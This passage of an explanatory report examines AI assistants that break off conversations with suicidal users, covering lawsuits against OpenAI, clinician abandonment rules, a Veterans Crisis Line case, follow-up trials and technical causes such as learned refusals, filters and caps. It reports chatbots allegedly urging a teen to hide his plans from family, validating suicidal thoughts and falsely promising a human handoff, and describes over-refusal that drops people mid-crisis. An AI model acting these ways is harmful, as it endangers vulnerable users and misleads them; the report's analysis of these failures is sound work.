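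Some of the Raines' allegations would still fit an undertaking claim. They say that ChatGPT told Adam it had seen sides of him that his brother hadn't, and that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him, it urged him to keep this from his family. If they proved this, the case would resemble *Zelenko*, where the store kept other helpers away. A helper can increase the danger in this way without leaving. The Raines' lawyers probably preferred strict product liability because it doesn't require them to show that OpenAI was careless or undertook anything.

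OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported, the company called the death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

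The argument about older risk factors concerns causation and resembles the one that succeeded in *Nally*, where doctors had been treating the young man for weeks. The 100 referrals bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Under Justice Kaufman's standard in *Nally*, untrained counsellors had to recognise their limits and recommend medical help, and OpenAI could argue that each referral did this.

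A juror might not think the 100 referrals settle the matter, because each one gave the company a chance to notice that the user wasn't getting help. Each referral is also evidence that the product had detected signs of danger, which a claimant under § 323 would otherwise have to prove. And the parents are suing over what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, which the count leaves out.

*How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a Mondaq article by practising lawyers, reported after the *Garcia* settlement that the *Raine* court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and that no court had adopted a general theory of duty for these cases.

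### The coordinated cases and later suits

A procedural order then delayed any ruling on duty. In *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought *Raine* and eleven other suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until they had a coordination trial judge. In the meantime, he barred further argument over whether the complaints stated valid claims, the stage at which a court would normally first rule on duty.

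Of the eight suits in the original request for coordination, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In one of the five, *Shamblin*, the parents allege, among other things, that ChatGPT announced a handoff to a human that it could not make. This is probably the closest any of these suits comes to the call-taker's "Okay, right away" in *De Long*. Even so, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the plaintiffs in this group of cases as relying on familiar doctrines such as strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

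The April 2026 ruling in the Soelberg case settled only where the case would proceed, not whether OpenAI owed a duty to Stein-Erik Soelberg or his mother, Suzanne Adams. Soelberg killed her and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlapped with the state one. Seeborg refused on 13 April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the risk of a user harming himself may differ from the risk of his harming somebody else, and that the company may not have known about both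 risks to the same degree.

Newer suits add other legal theories, but not assumed duty. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15 when he died by suicide. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. The listed grounds include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter and deliberately aiding suicide, and the lawyers expect all three cases to join the coordinated proceeding. A November suit against Google, involving its Gemini assistant and a 13-year-old girl, is also for product liability, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

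A different theory comes closer to the duties of a clinician. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it advised their daughter about her medication. The *Nally* court left open whether counsellors who present themselves as professionals could be liable, and the parents' claim raises a similar question about software.

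### The undertaking claim in Lines

One complaint does use the words "negligent undertaking". Michael Lines, 34, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation Complaint*, filed on 1 July 2026, he alleges that GPT-4o had spent weeks encouraging his delusion that he was Jesus Christ. His seventh claim, for negligent undertaking, is only against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and does not concern a chatbot that began to help.

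Lines argues that OpenAI owed consumers various duties about the safety of its products and set up teams to carry them out, and that nobody expected Altman to do that work. He allegedly took charge of it and ordered the teams to finish within days what would normally take months, so that OpenAI could release GPT-4o a day before a competitor's model. Lines argues that Altman thereby increased the risk to consumers and took over a duty that OpenAI owed them.

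Those last two points match alternatives in § 324A, which covers a service to one person that protects someone else. Here the service was Altman's work for OpenAI, which should have protected users. The claim is probably meant to make Altman personally liable, since the company already faces the other claims. On this theory, the careless undertaking was over by May 2024, when OpenAI released the model, and the claim doesn't depend on Lines having asked ChatGPT for help.

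One paragraph of Lines's complaint refers to "Sam's death", but Lines's first name is Michael and he survived. His lawyers may have reused the text from another complaint, so Lines's complaint may not be unique.

The same document contains allegations that could support an undertaking claim based on the conversation itself. Lines alleges that on the day of his attempt he wrote "I need you to help me", and that GPT-4o gave him no crisis line and replied "I'm not going anywhere." In an undertaking claim, that reply would be the assurance, and his lawyers would have to show that he gave up other help because of it. They instead use it as evidence that OpenAI designed the model to make users dependent. They come close to a reliance argument in their failure-to-warn claim, where they say that hotline messages "created a false impression of safety" while the conversation continued. But Lines also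 wants the court to order automatic termination of conversations about self-harm, which would fit poorly with a claim that OpenAI owed him continued help.

The claims in *Raine*, in the two Soelberg suits and in Tech Justice Law's summary of the October cases don't include the conversational version either. Another complaint may already plead it, since new suits keep arriving. Its absence from these is not very surprising, because a lawyer can open a complaint by quoting a harmful reply, but a notice that a free session has ended looks unimportant. Families may also find it hard to learn that a break mattered, because the log stops there. The lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to how often assistants stop helping people in the middle of a crisis.

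### Why a duty to warn is different

Discussions of chatbots and danger often turn to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which concerns another kind of duty. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her about two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

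The psychologist's duty in *Tarasoff* came from his relationship with his patient, and he owed it to a woman who had never asked him for anything. An assumed duty comes from the act of helping and is owed to the person who received the help. A therapist may have to break a patient's confidence to satisfy *Tarasoff*, whereas someone who has started helping Dana mostly has to finish carefully or make sure that she isn't worse off when they stop.

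*Tarasoff* therefore does little to help Dana, who threatened nobody else. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend it to suicide and refused to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter was at risk. Many people who confide in chatbots would be relieved, since a duty to warn could alert the relatives they were trying not to burden. If Dana had named a manager she meant to hurt, the manager might try to rely on *Tarasoff*. A court would then have to treat a software company's relationship with its users as similar to a therapist's with patients, which the *Nally* majority declined to do even for pastors.

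OpenAI is already disputing in court whether it owes a duty to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

Protecting a third party can also mean cutting off the user's access. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ruled that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account should stay blocked, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported. His former girlfriend had told the court that he had recently left a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. If a user in his position had been in the middle of making a safety plan with ChatGPT,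 the same block would have ended it, and the company would have needed a way to protect her without leaving him with no one to turn to.

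## What do clinicians and crisis lines owe when contact ends, and does it change outcomes?

Doctors, therapists and crisis counsellors often have to end contact with somebody who may still be in danger, for example because the therapist is moving away or a caller has stopped answering. Their professions have rules for this, and patients can sue a doctor who leaves too abruptly. Researchers have been running trials since 1969 to find out whether people fare better when a helper stays in touch.

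### When leaving a patient becomes abandonment

Courts treat the abandonment of a patient as a kind of malpractice. A Texas court in *Lee v. Dewbre* (1962) described it as a doctor's breaking off the relationship alone, without reasonable notice, while the patient still needs medical care. StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, adds that the relationship must exist before anyone can abandon it. Put together, the claim has five parts:

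1. The clinician and the patient had a professional relationship.
2. The clinician ended it without the patient's agreement.
3. The patient still needed care.
4. The clinician gave too little notice, or left the patient without an adequate replacement.
5. The patient came to harm as a result.

An abandonment claim against a doctor depends on whether the patient still needed care and could get it elsewhere, so a patient with nobody else to turn to has a stronger case. Unlike a company defending a claim under § 42, the doctor can't defend against the claim by showing that half a course of treatment left the patient better off than no treatment.

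Dana would have difficulty with the first part of an abandonment claim. No clinician has accepted her as a patient, so a court would have to treat a chat with a general-purpose product as a professional relationship. The *Nally* court refused to treat even pastoral counselling that way. Abandonment is therefore more useful as a description of a bad way to end contact than as a legal claim she could win.

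Abandonment is also a narrow claim. Justia's *CACI No. 509. Abandonment of Patient*, which reproduces California's standard jury instruction, quotes a 2022 ruling that the instruction applies only when a physician accepted responsibility and then withdrew with too little notice for treatment to continue in time. Careless treatment by a doctor who stays is ordinary malpractice. Similarly, the Raines are suing over what ChatGPT wrote while it stayed in the conversation, whereas Dana would complain that the assistant left.

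### What the professional codes require

The American Medical Association's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) requires a physician who is thinking of withdrawing to tell the patient "long enough in advance to permit the patient to secure another physician", and to help transfer the patient's care when appropriate. At the start of the relationship, the physician should also warn the patient of anything that might foreseeably interrupt care. A usage cap is easily foreseeable because the company sets it in advance.

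Counsellors have a more detailed code. The 2026 draft of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* forbids them to "abandon or neglect clients" and requires them to help arrange for treatment to continue through holidays and illness and after the relationship ends. They may end counselling when a client no longer needs help, isn't likely to benefit, is being harmed by it, or doesn't pay the agreed fees. They must first offer counselling about the ending and, when necessary, recommend someone else. The association planned to publish a final version in autumn 2026.

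Under the draft code, counsellors who lack the competence to help a client should not begin or continue, and should suggest alternatives. If the client declines those alternatives, counsellors "discontinue the relationship". This rule makes most sense for a client who has days or weeks to choose between counsellors. Taken literally, it would also be a reason to leave Dana, because the assistant is not a qualified counsellor and she may well refuse a helpline. But applying it at midnight to someone halfway through a safety plan would conflict with the code's ban on abandonment, which follows this rule.

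The American Psychological Association's ethics code has similar grounds for ending therapy and also requires psychologists to counsel clients and suggest other providers beforehand. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* explains that psychologists may skip these steps if the client, or someone close to the client, threatens or endangers them. Physical danger to the helper is a good reason to leave abruptly, but a chatbot faces no real equivalent. The code is under revision, and the association's *Ethics Committee Presents* listed a session on the current draft for August 2026.

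The psychologists' code contains another exception, for cases where a third-party payer such as an insurer makes a proper ending impossible. This is probably the closest parallel to a usage cap in any of the codes. But a therapist whose patient loses insurance cover is bound by someone else's decision, and an AI company can't use that excuse because it both provides the service and decides when the free messages run out.

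The duty of notice implies that a clinician can't leave in the middle of a crisis, although none of these rules directly forbids it. If a patient can't find another helper in the time available, no notice the clinician can give will be enough. The liability insurer NORCAL Group's *Dismissing a Patient in Labor Leads to Physician Removal* explicitly advises doctors to resolve or stabilise an acute condition before they start to end the relationship. Its example is a woman in active labour, who can't go looking for another obstetrician. An Australian article, *Ending the doctor–patient relationship*, likewise warns that a doctor may be liable for harm in an emergency or before the patient has found care elsewhere.

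The American Counseling Association points out in its existing code that breaking a professional code is not the same as breaking the law. The codes are still useful for judging an assistant because they record what experienced helpers think a decent ending requires. But they were written for long relationships, and Dana has been confiding in the assistant for less than an hour, so crisis lines are closer to her situation.

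### How a crisis line ends a conversation

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of local centres that people can call, text or message online. Its counsellors often don't know who is contacting them and will probably never speak to that person again, so the Lifeline has focused mostly on what must happen before the contact ends.

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Draper, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) describes the Lifeline's policy for callers who may be about to attempt suicide. Counsellors first try to get the caller's cooperation in staying safe. If that fails and the danger is immediate, they send emergency services even without consent. They are also expected to check whether emergency services reached the person, so requesting help does not complete the transfer.

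Crisis counsellors fairly often send help without consent when they judge a caller to be at imminent risk. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied reports on 491 such calls to Lifeline. Counsellors got the caller to collaborate in 76.4% of the calls and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 24.6%. A chatbot that doesn't have the user's location or a link to dispatchers can't send help this way.

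This power deters some people from using crisis lines, because they fear that a counsellor will send the police. The same fear of consequences leads some users to confide in AI. Dana may have told the assistant about her crisis partly because it can't send anyone, which also leaves it few options if she stops answering.

Follow-up developed later than the rules for the call itself. Federal grants paid some Lifeline centres to ring suicidal callers back over the following days and weeks, if the callers agreed. Following up is harder when a conversation breaks off, because the counsellor has to decide whether the person has gone to bed or something has gone wrong, as a counsellor on another line had to in 2021.

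### A conversation with the Veterans Crisis Line

In early 2021, a veteran in their thirties died by suicide less than an hour after last writing to the Veterans Crisis Line, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023), a report by the department's inspector general, reconstructs what happened.

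The veteran sent the first text at 10:14 p.m. A week earlier, a psychiatrist had rated their immediate risk as moderate to low. At 10:30 they wrote that they had been about to attempt suicide when they decided to get in touch, and it emerged that they had the means close by. The responder suggested a breathing exercise. Afterwards the veteran admitted they had not been "entirely honest" and made a remark that the inspectors and two of three outside experts interpreted as describing a suicide attempt during the exercise. The third expert thought nobody could know. The responder didn't ask what the remark meant and suggested taking a shower or talking to a relative in the house.

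This relative was already central to the veteran's safety plan, and the veteran had offered to let the responder talk to them. At 11:02 the veteran wrote that they had texted the relative a "hint" to put the plan into action. The responder replied that it was good they had an organised plan, and the veteran never wrote again. The responder then sent a supportive message, asked three times whether the veteran was still there, announced that the session would close, and, in a last message at 11:29, advised contacting the line again for more help. The autopsy put the time of death at 11:40. The relative had received the text, and went to look when the veteran didn't come indoors.

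The responder followed the line's rules for closing the session. Responders were told to end a text session after one prompt and 15 minutes of silence, giving a brief reason and a reminder to get in touch again. This responder waited nearly twice as long. VA OIG found the closure consistent with the guidance, given that the responder believed the veteran was not at imminent risk and had a safety plan. But that belief rested on a disclosure the responder hadn't followed up and a plan nobody had confirmed. A rule for ending contact that depends on the helper's estimate of the danger will fail whenever that estimate is wrong.

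The inspectors found that, during the silence, the responder could have switched from text to a phone call, which the line required when a person would benefit from talking, or contacted the relative. Asked about this, the responder answered, "I can't say that I considered it." One outside expert supplied another crisis service's written rules, which require staff to phone when a text or chat ends abruptly if the person has discussed suicide and there is no safety plan or other resolution. VA OIG also cited national guidelines that give crisis services the goal of "verifying that the hand-off has occurred". The veteran's hint had been sent, but the responder did not know whether anyone had understood it.

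All this is easier to see in hindsight. The veteran's messages were contradictory, and in one of them the veteran wrote that they were not going to die that day. A phone call might have gone unanswered. The inspectors concluded that the failure to involve the relative contributed to what followed, but no review can establish that a call would have prevented the death.

The line's managers had little chance of catching such mistakes. The responder's regular job was to assess other people's conversations, and this was an overtime shift. Nobody had monitored the responder's own conversations since January 2019. The line had also offered texting for more than ten years without keeping the texts, so the inspectors had to work from the relative's screenshots, which showed 80 of the veteran's messages. An AI company should find it easier to review conversations, because it usually has the whole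 log.

The follow-up went wrong too. Hospital staff phoned on the next two days and reached nobody, then learned of the death from a sheriff's department on the fourth day. The crisis line knew within ten days, but its programme of supportive letters to people who had been in touch kept writing to the veteran's home until day 85, which added to the family's distress. Any company planning automatic check-ins after a crisis should study this case, because a message sent without checking what has happened since can do harm, however kind its wording.

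The VA's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations. According to The American Legion's *Senators plead for improved response to veterans suicides*, an official later told senators that the department was monitoring responders and working on its text records.

Dana's text to Jo would have the same weakness as the veteran's hint. If she sends it at midnight, Jo may be asleep, or may read a vague message and decide to ring in the morning. If Dana tells the assistant she has sent it, the assistant would need to ask whether Jo had answered, and perhaps help Dana write a message Jo couldn't mistake for an ordinary late-night text.

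### Do letters and calls afterwards save lives?

The idea of sending supportive letters goes back to a trial in San Francisco. Motto and Bostrom (2001), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, followed 843 people who had been in hospital because of depression or suicidal thoughts and had then refused further treatment. They randomly assigned 389 of them to receive 24 short letters over five years, monthly at first and quarterly later. A staff member who had interviewed the person in hospital sent the letters and asked for nothing in return.

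After two years, 1.8% of the people who got letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of those who didn't. In a group of 389, that means about seven fewer deaths than at the other group's rate. After five years the rates were 3.9% and 4.6%, a difference of about three deaths, and by the fourteenth year there was no difference. Perhaps the letters worked best while they were frequent, or perhaps they helped people through the most dangerous period and mattered less afterward. The result is remarkable for such a cheap intervention, but it rests on a handful of deaths in a study that began half a century ago.

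Later researchers mostly counted suicide attempts, which are more common than deaths and so easier to study. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports the ED-SAFE study, in which eight US emergency departments enrolled 1,376 people who had recently attempted or considered suicide. In three phases, the departments gave ordinary care, then screened all patients for suicide risk, then added extra help to the screening. That help included a second risk assessment, a safety plan the patient filled in alone, and up to seven phone calls over the following year, with up to four more to a relative or friend.

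In the ordinary-care phase, 22.9% of participants attempted suicide within a year. Screening alone made no clear difference, at 21.5%. When the package of extra help was added, the figure was 18.3%, which would mean one fewer person attempting suicide for about every 22 who received the package. The margin of error for that comparison just includes no effect, although the total number of attempts also fell. Because the phases ran one after another, changes in the departments over time could account for some of the difference. Only about three in five of those offered the package completed at least one call.

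*Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) examined something closer to what Dana's assistant attempted. At five VA hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient before discharge, then phoned at least twice, starting within about three days, to check on the patient's risk and go over the plan. Over six months, 3.0% of these 1,186 patients had a recorded suicide attempt or other suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of 454 patients at four similar hospitals that gave usual care. The patients who got plans and calls also had about twice the odds of attending a mental health appointment. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the study doesn't show how much of any benefit came from the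 plan and how much from the calls.

The evidence on crisis-line callers is weaker, though more directly relevant. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *Follow-up with Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 550 callers who had received follow-up calls from six centres. Of these, 79.6% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said the calls had kept them safe. These numbers are very high, but there was no comparison group, and the people who agreed to further calls and then to an interview were probably the ones who liked the calls. People are also not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise.

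In an earlier study from the same group, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and reached 380 of them again within about three weeks. On average, callers became less suicidal during the call. The strongest predictor of whether they were suicidal afterwards was how much they intended to die when the call ended. This doesn't prove that a better ending would have helped them, since the callers who were still determined to die may have been the most ill. But it is a good reason to ask about intent again before stopping, rather than rely on an answer from the beginning of the conversation. Dana said at the start that she didn't expect to act within the hour, and by turn 30 that answer may be out of date.

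Several other trials found less evidence of benefit. In a trial of 658 suicidal US soldiers and marines, Comtois, Kerbrat and colleagues (2019) sent some of them 11 caring text messages over a year. The messages had no effect on the two main outcomes, current suicidal thoughts and incidents serious enough to need hospital care or evacuation. Fewer of those who got messages reported a suicide attempt (9.0%, compared with 14.9%), but this was a secondary outcome, and testing several outcomes can produce an occasional positive result by chance. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) studied more than 100,000 veterans who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line. Results were similar whether letters were signed by a clinician or a fellow veteran, but everyone in the trial got letters, so this comparison can't show whether they worked.

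Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care alone or with one of two additional offers. One offer was regular outreach by a care manager, largely through online messages, and it didn't reduce self-harm. The other was an online course in coping skills with some support from a coach. People offered the course had a rate of self-harm about 29% higher than those in usual care. The reason is unclear, and many people never took up the help they were offered. But the course was well designed and based on an established therapy, so the result is a reason to doubt that adding digital support is always harmless.

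Reviews that pool the trials find modestly favourable evidence on suicide attempts and uncertain evidence on deaths. Doupnik, Rudd and colleagues (2020) combined 14 studies of brief help in hospitals and clinics and found that it reduced the odds of a later suicide attempt by about 31%. Milner, Carter and colleagues (2015) looked at letters, postcards, calls and cards with emergency numbers, and found about a third fewer repeat episodes of self-harm per person but no clear drop in the number of people who harmed themselves again. Their estimate for deaths was compatible with anything from a 76% reduction in the odds to a 38% increase. A doctor could reasonably conclude from this that a follow-up call is worth making, but should not promise that it will save a life.

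### Adding contact and taking it away

All of these studies tested the effect of adding contact, not the effect of a helper breaking it off partway through. No ethics board would approve a study that cut off contact with half of a group of suicidal people.

Even if extra contact prevents some attempts, the trials don't show that losing contact causes any. In the comparison groups, the people in San Francisco who got no letters weren't expecting any, and the patients in ordinary emergency care had been through a normal discharge. Dana, by contrast, has just confided in someone for the first time and been told they would write the text to Jo together. We can't predict from these trials how being dropped at that point would affect her. It might hurt her more than never having had the help, particularly if she takes it as confirmation that she is a burden. It might also matter very little, and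 she might put the phone down and go to sleep.

Studies of hospital discharge come closer, because they follow people after intensive help ends. Chung, Ryan and colleagues (2017) pooled 100 studies of people leaving psychiatric hospitals and found a suicide rate of 1,132 per 100,000 person-years in the first three months, more than twice the average over the whole follow-up period. Risk is highest soon after discharge, but this doesn't show that discharge causes it, since hospitals admit people because they are in danger.

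The other gap is that the contact came from people. In the San Francisco study, the letter writer had met each patient, and in the VA study, the callers had the patient's plan in front of them. If the benefit comes from knowing that a particular person remembers you, a message from a model may not provide it. If it comes from being reminded of the plan at the right moment, a model could do that about as well. We can't tell which from the existing trials of letters and calls, but trials of automated follow-up with suicidal users could settle it.

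So the case for a careful exit does not depend on proof that it prevents deaths. Warning Dana before she reaches a cap, or letting her finish the plan, takes little effort, and the codes would require as much from a human helper out of decency alone. The evidence matters more for expensive or risky measures, such as automatic check-ins or alerts to relatives, and a company should want to see trials before adopting those.

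### Which duties carry over to an assistant

An assistant has no licence, may not remember earlier conversations, and in most products can write only in reply to the user. These limits make some clinical duties harder to apply to an assistant than others.

| What clinicians or crisis lines do | Does it carry over? | Main limit for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Warn early about likely interruptions | Yes | The company has to pass the model or the interface the relevant limits |
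| Give notice before stopping | Yes, in minutes or messages instead of weeks | Nobody can give notice of a sudden outage |
| Avoid stopping while the crisis is acute | Yes, for caps, filters and changes of model | The product has to recognise the crisis |
| Suggest another helper | Yes | The user may have come to avoid other people |
| Tell the next helper what has happened | Partly | It needs the user's consent and a way to send the information |
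| Check that a protective step has happened | Partly | It has only the user's word |
| Get back in touch after silence | Only if the product can send messages | Someone else may see them, or circumstances may have changed |
| Send emergency services or alert relatives without consent | Not by default | It has no confirmed identity or location, and no authority to act |
| Decide that the person no longer needs help | No | It has no clinical training or licence, and can't examine anyone |

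The duties in the first four rows don't require a licence or a memory. They depend mostly on how the company designs the product. For example, a company can show a countdown before a cap, just as it can before a discount expires. The last row matters because professionals may end care when they judge that the patient no longer needs it. An assistant isn't qualified to make that judgement, so it shouldn't tell Dana that she is safe now. It can ask her how she is, compare her answer with what she said earlier, and let her decide when to stop unless something outside the conversation forces an ending.

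The responder in the veteran's case eventually had to close the silent session to be free for the next person. An assistant can leave a chat open all night and still help others, so it doesn't need a 15-minute rule. But it would have sent none of the responder's messages after 11:02, because the veteran had stopped writing. An assistant that can't write first should not promise to check on anyone tomorrow. If it has memory, it can promise to ask how the person is doing the next time they come back.

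A crisis line that loses contact can phone the person, call a relative or send someone to the door. An assistant may get no second chance, so it shouldn't leave the most protective step until the end of the plan. The standard safety-plan form puts making the surroundings safer last, and Dana's assistant followed that order, dealing with the text to Jo before the flat. The Veterans Crisis Line tells its responders to discuss nearby means of suicide immediately. Under that guidance, the assistant should have turned to making the flat safer as soon as Dana mentioned it, and the break at turn 30 would then have left her in much less danger.

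## Why do assistants break off, and how do users take it?

The responder on the Veterans Crisis Line chose to close the session, but no one makes a decision about Dana at turn 30. Her assistant stops because of how the company trained the model, how much text the model can take in, or a limit on free messages that someone at the company set months ago. Each cause needs a different fix, and better training solves only some of them.

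### Refusals the model has learned

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will continue almost anything, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers then train it further on example replies and on ratings, which are low for replies that give dangerous details and high for refusals of dangerous requests. The model therefore tends to refuse messages that resemble those requests. A person who confides suicidal thoughts uses many of the same words as a person who asks for a method, and *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) found signs that both can set off the same learned refusal.

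The scoring can also push a model towards refusing whenever a message is ambiguous. If raters penalised a dangerous answer 50 times as heavily as a needless refusal, a model that minimises its expected penalty would refuse whenever the chance of a dangerous request was above 1 in 51, or about 2%. At that threshold, it would refuse 50 harmless messages for every dangerous one. The 50-to-1 penalty is invented, but developers have good reason to treat a dangerous answer as much worse than a needless refusal.

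This calculation assumes that the model must either answer in full or refuse. OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a method called "safe completions", which trains the model to help as far as it safely can, for example by leaving out details. OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5 and was still building on it in May 2026. A model trained this way should rarely refuse outright at turn 30, because a text to the user's sister contains nothing that needs leaving out.

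### Filters that replace the reply

A filter is a separate program that scores the user's message or the assistant's draft reply. If the score passes a threshold, the product withholds the draft and shows something else, such as a hotline card. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its classifiers automatically blocked replies that went against the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and for people who hadn't logged in. So the model may have written Dana a good reply that she never sees.

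In safety planning, the assistant has to ask Dana what is in the flat to help make it safer. A filter that looks for talk of dangerous items may block that question, even though a crisis counsellor would ask it.

OpenAI was worried about the opposite error. It had found that some replies got through because the classifier underestimated how serious they were, and it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold stops more of the dangerous replies but also more of the good ones, and the post doesn't estimate how many good replies would be stopped.

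Showing the card beneath the reply would avoid much of this problem. Participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* ranked six responses to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Their top choice was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources, which they ranked above showing the resources immediately. A filter that replaces the reply removes that acknowledgement. The participants were judging a hypothetical message, so their ranking is evidence of what people prefer, not of what keeps them safe.

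### Threads that outgrow the model

The model itself keeps no record of Dana between messages. Each time she writes, the product gives it the text of the thread, and it writes the next reply from that text. Once the thread is longer than the context limit, the product has to refuse further messages, cut the oldest part, or replace the older messages with a summary.

Cutting the oldest part of a conversation is worst for someone who disclosed early and then talked for hours, because the disclosure is cut first. It would harm Dana less, because weeks of work emails come before her disclosure and would be cut first.

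A summary is riskier for her. If the thread holds 100,000 words about work and tonight's messages add 3,000, a 500-word summary that covered each subject in proportion to its length would have about 15 words on the crisis. That is enough to record that she is suicidal, but hardly enough to include her warning signs, Jo's name and the step they haven't reached. The next reply might be fluent and kind but still miss most of the plan. Dana might not understand why, because her screen would usually still show every message. A company can reduce this risk by having the summariser keep disclosures, plans and promises in full, however little of the thread they take up.

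### Caps and changes of model

Companies set usage caps because every reply uses computing time. A simple cap counts messages or text, whatever the subject. The model has to process more text for each reply in a long thread, so a cap based on the amount of text will run out sooner for the people who have been talking longest.

OpenAI's August 2025 and May 2026 posts on crisis conversations discuss blocked replies, long chats and what carries over between chats, but neither mentions usage caps or the context limit. The omission is surprising because a cap is probably the easiest of these causes to fix. A company that already detects suicidal conversations could let a flagged one run for another ten or twenty messages past the cap. Some users would fake a crisis to get free messages, but the harm from that seems small, and the company could limit how often the extension applied.

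A product can also move the user to another model, either a cheaper one when the allowance runs out or one the company considers safer when the subject turns sensitive. The new model normally receives the text of the thread, including the promise about Jo, but it has been trained differently, sometimes very differently.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. After that, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 0.7%. No product would move Dana between rival companies' models in the middle of a chat, but versions from the same company differed too. In both OpenAI lines the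 researchers compared, the newer version kept recommending outside help through only about half as many refusals as the older one.

A new model might handle the rest of the plan better. But Dana would still find that the assistant now sounded like someone different, when she had told nobody else about her crisis.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In OpenAI's example, the assistant gives a hotline number, as intended, when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages over a long period, it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

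The post doesn't explain why this happens. One likely reason is that a model's replies depend on the text already in the conversation. At the start of a chat there is little of it, so habits from training have the most influence. After several hundred messages, the conversation has its own tone and pattern, which the model tends to continue. Long crisis conversations are also harder to collect and rate than short ones, so the training may have covered fewer of them.

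In this failure, unlike the others, the assistant continues the conversation but is no longer as careful as it was in the first hour, and the user gets no notice of the change. The Raines allege something similar.

OpenAI has since reported progress, putting an updated GPT-5 at over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The result is more reassuring if the percentage counts whole conversations, because the chance that one contains a bad reply would then be under 5%. If it counts single replies and mistakes are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult moments could have up to a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

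In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that ran across several conversations. It gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

Other companies' models have also had lapses late in a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a test with a simulated teenage girl who disclosed suicidal thoughts. At turn 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without any referral. At turn 20, Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. These are single runs, so they show that such lapses still happen but can't show how often they do.

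### Starting again the next day

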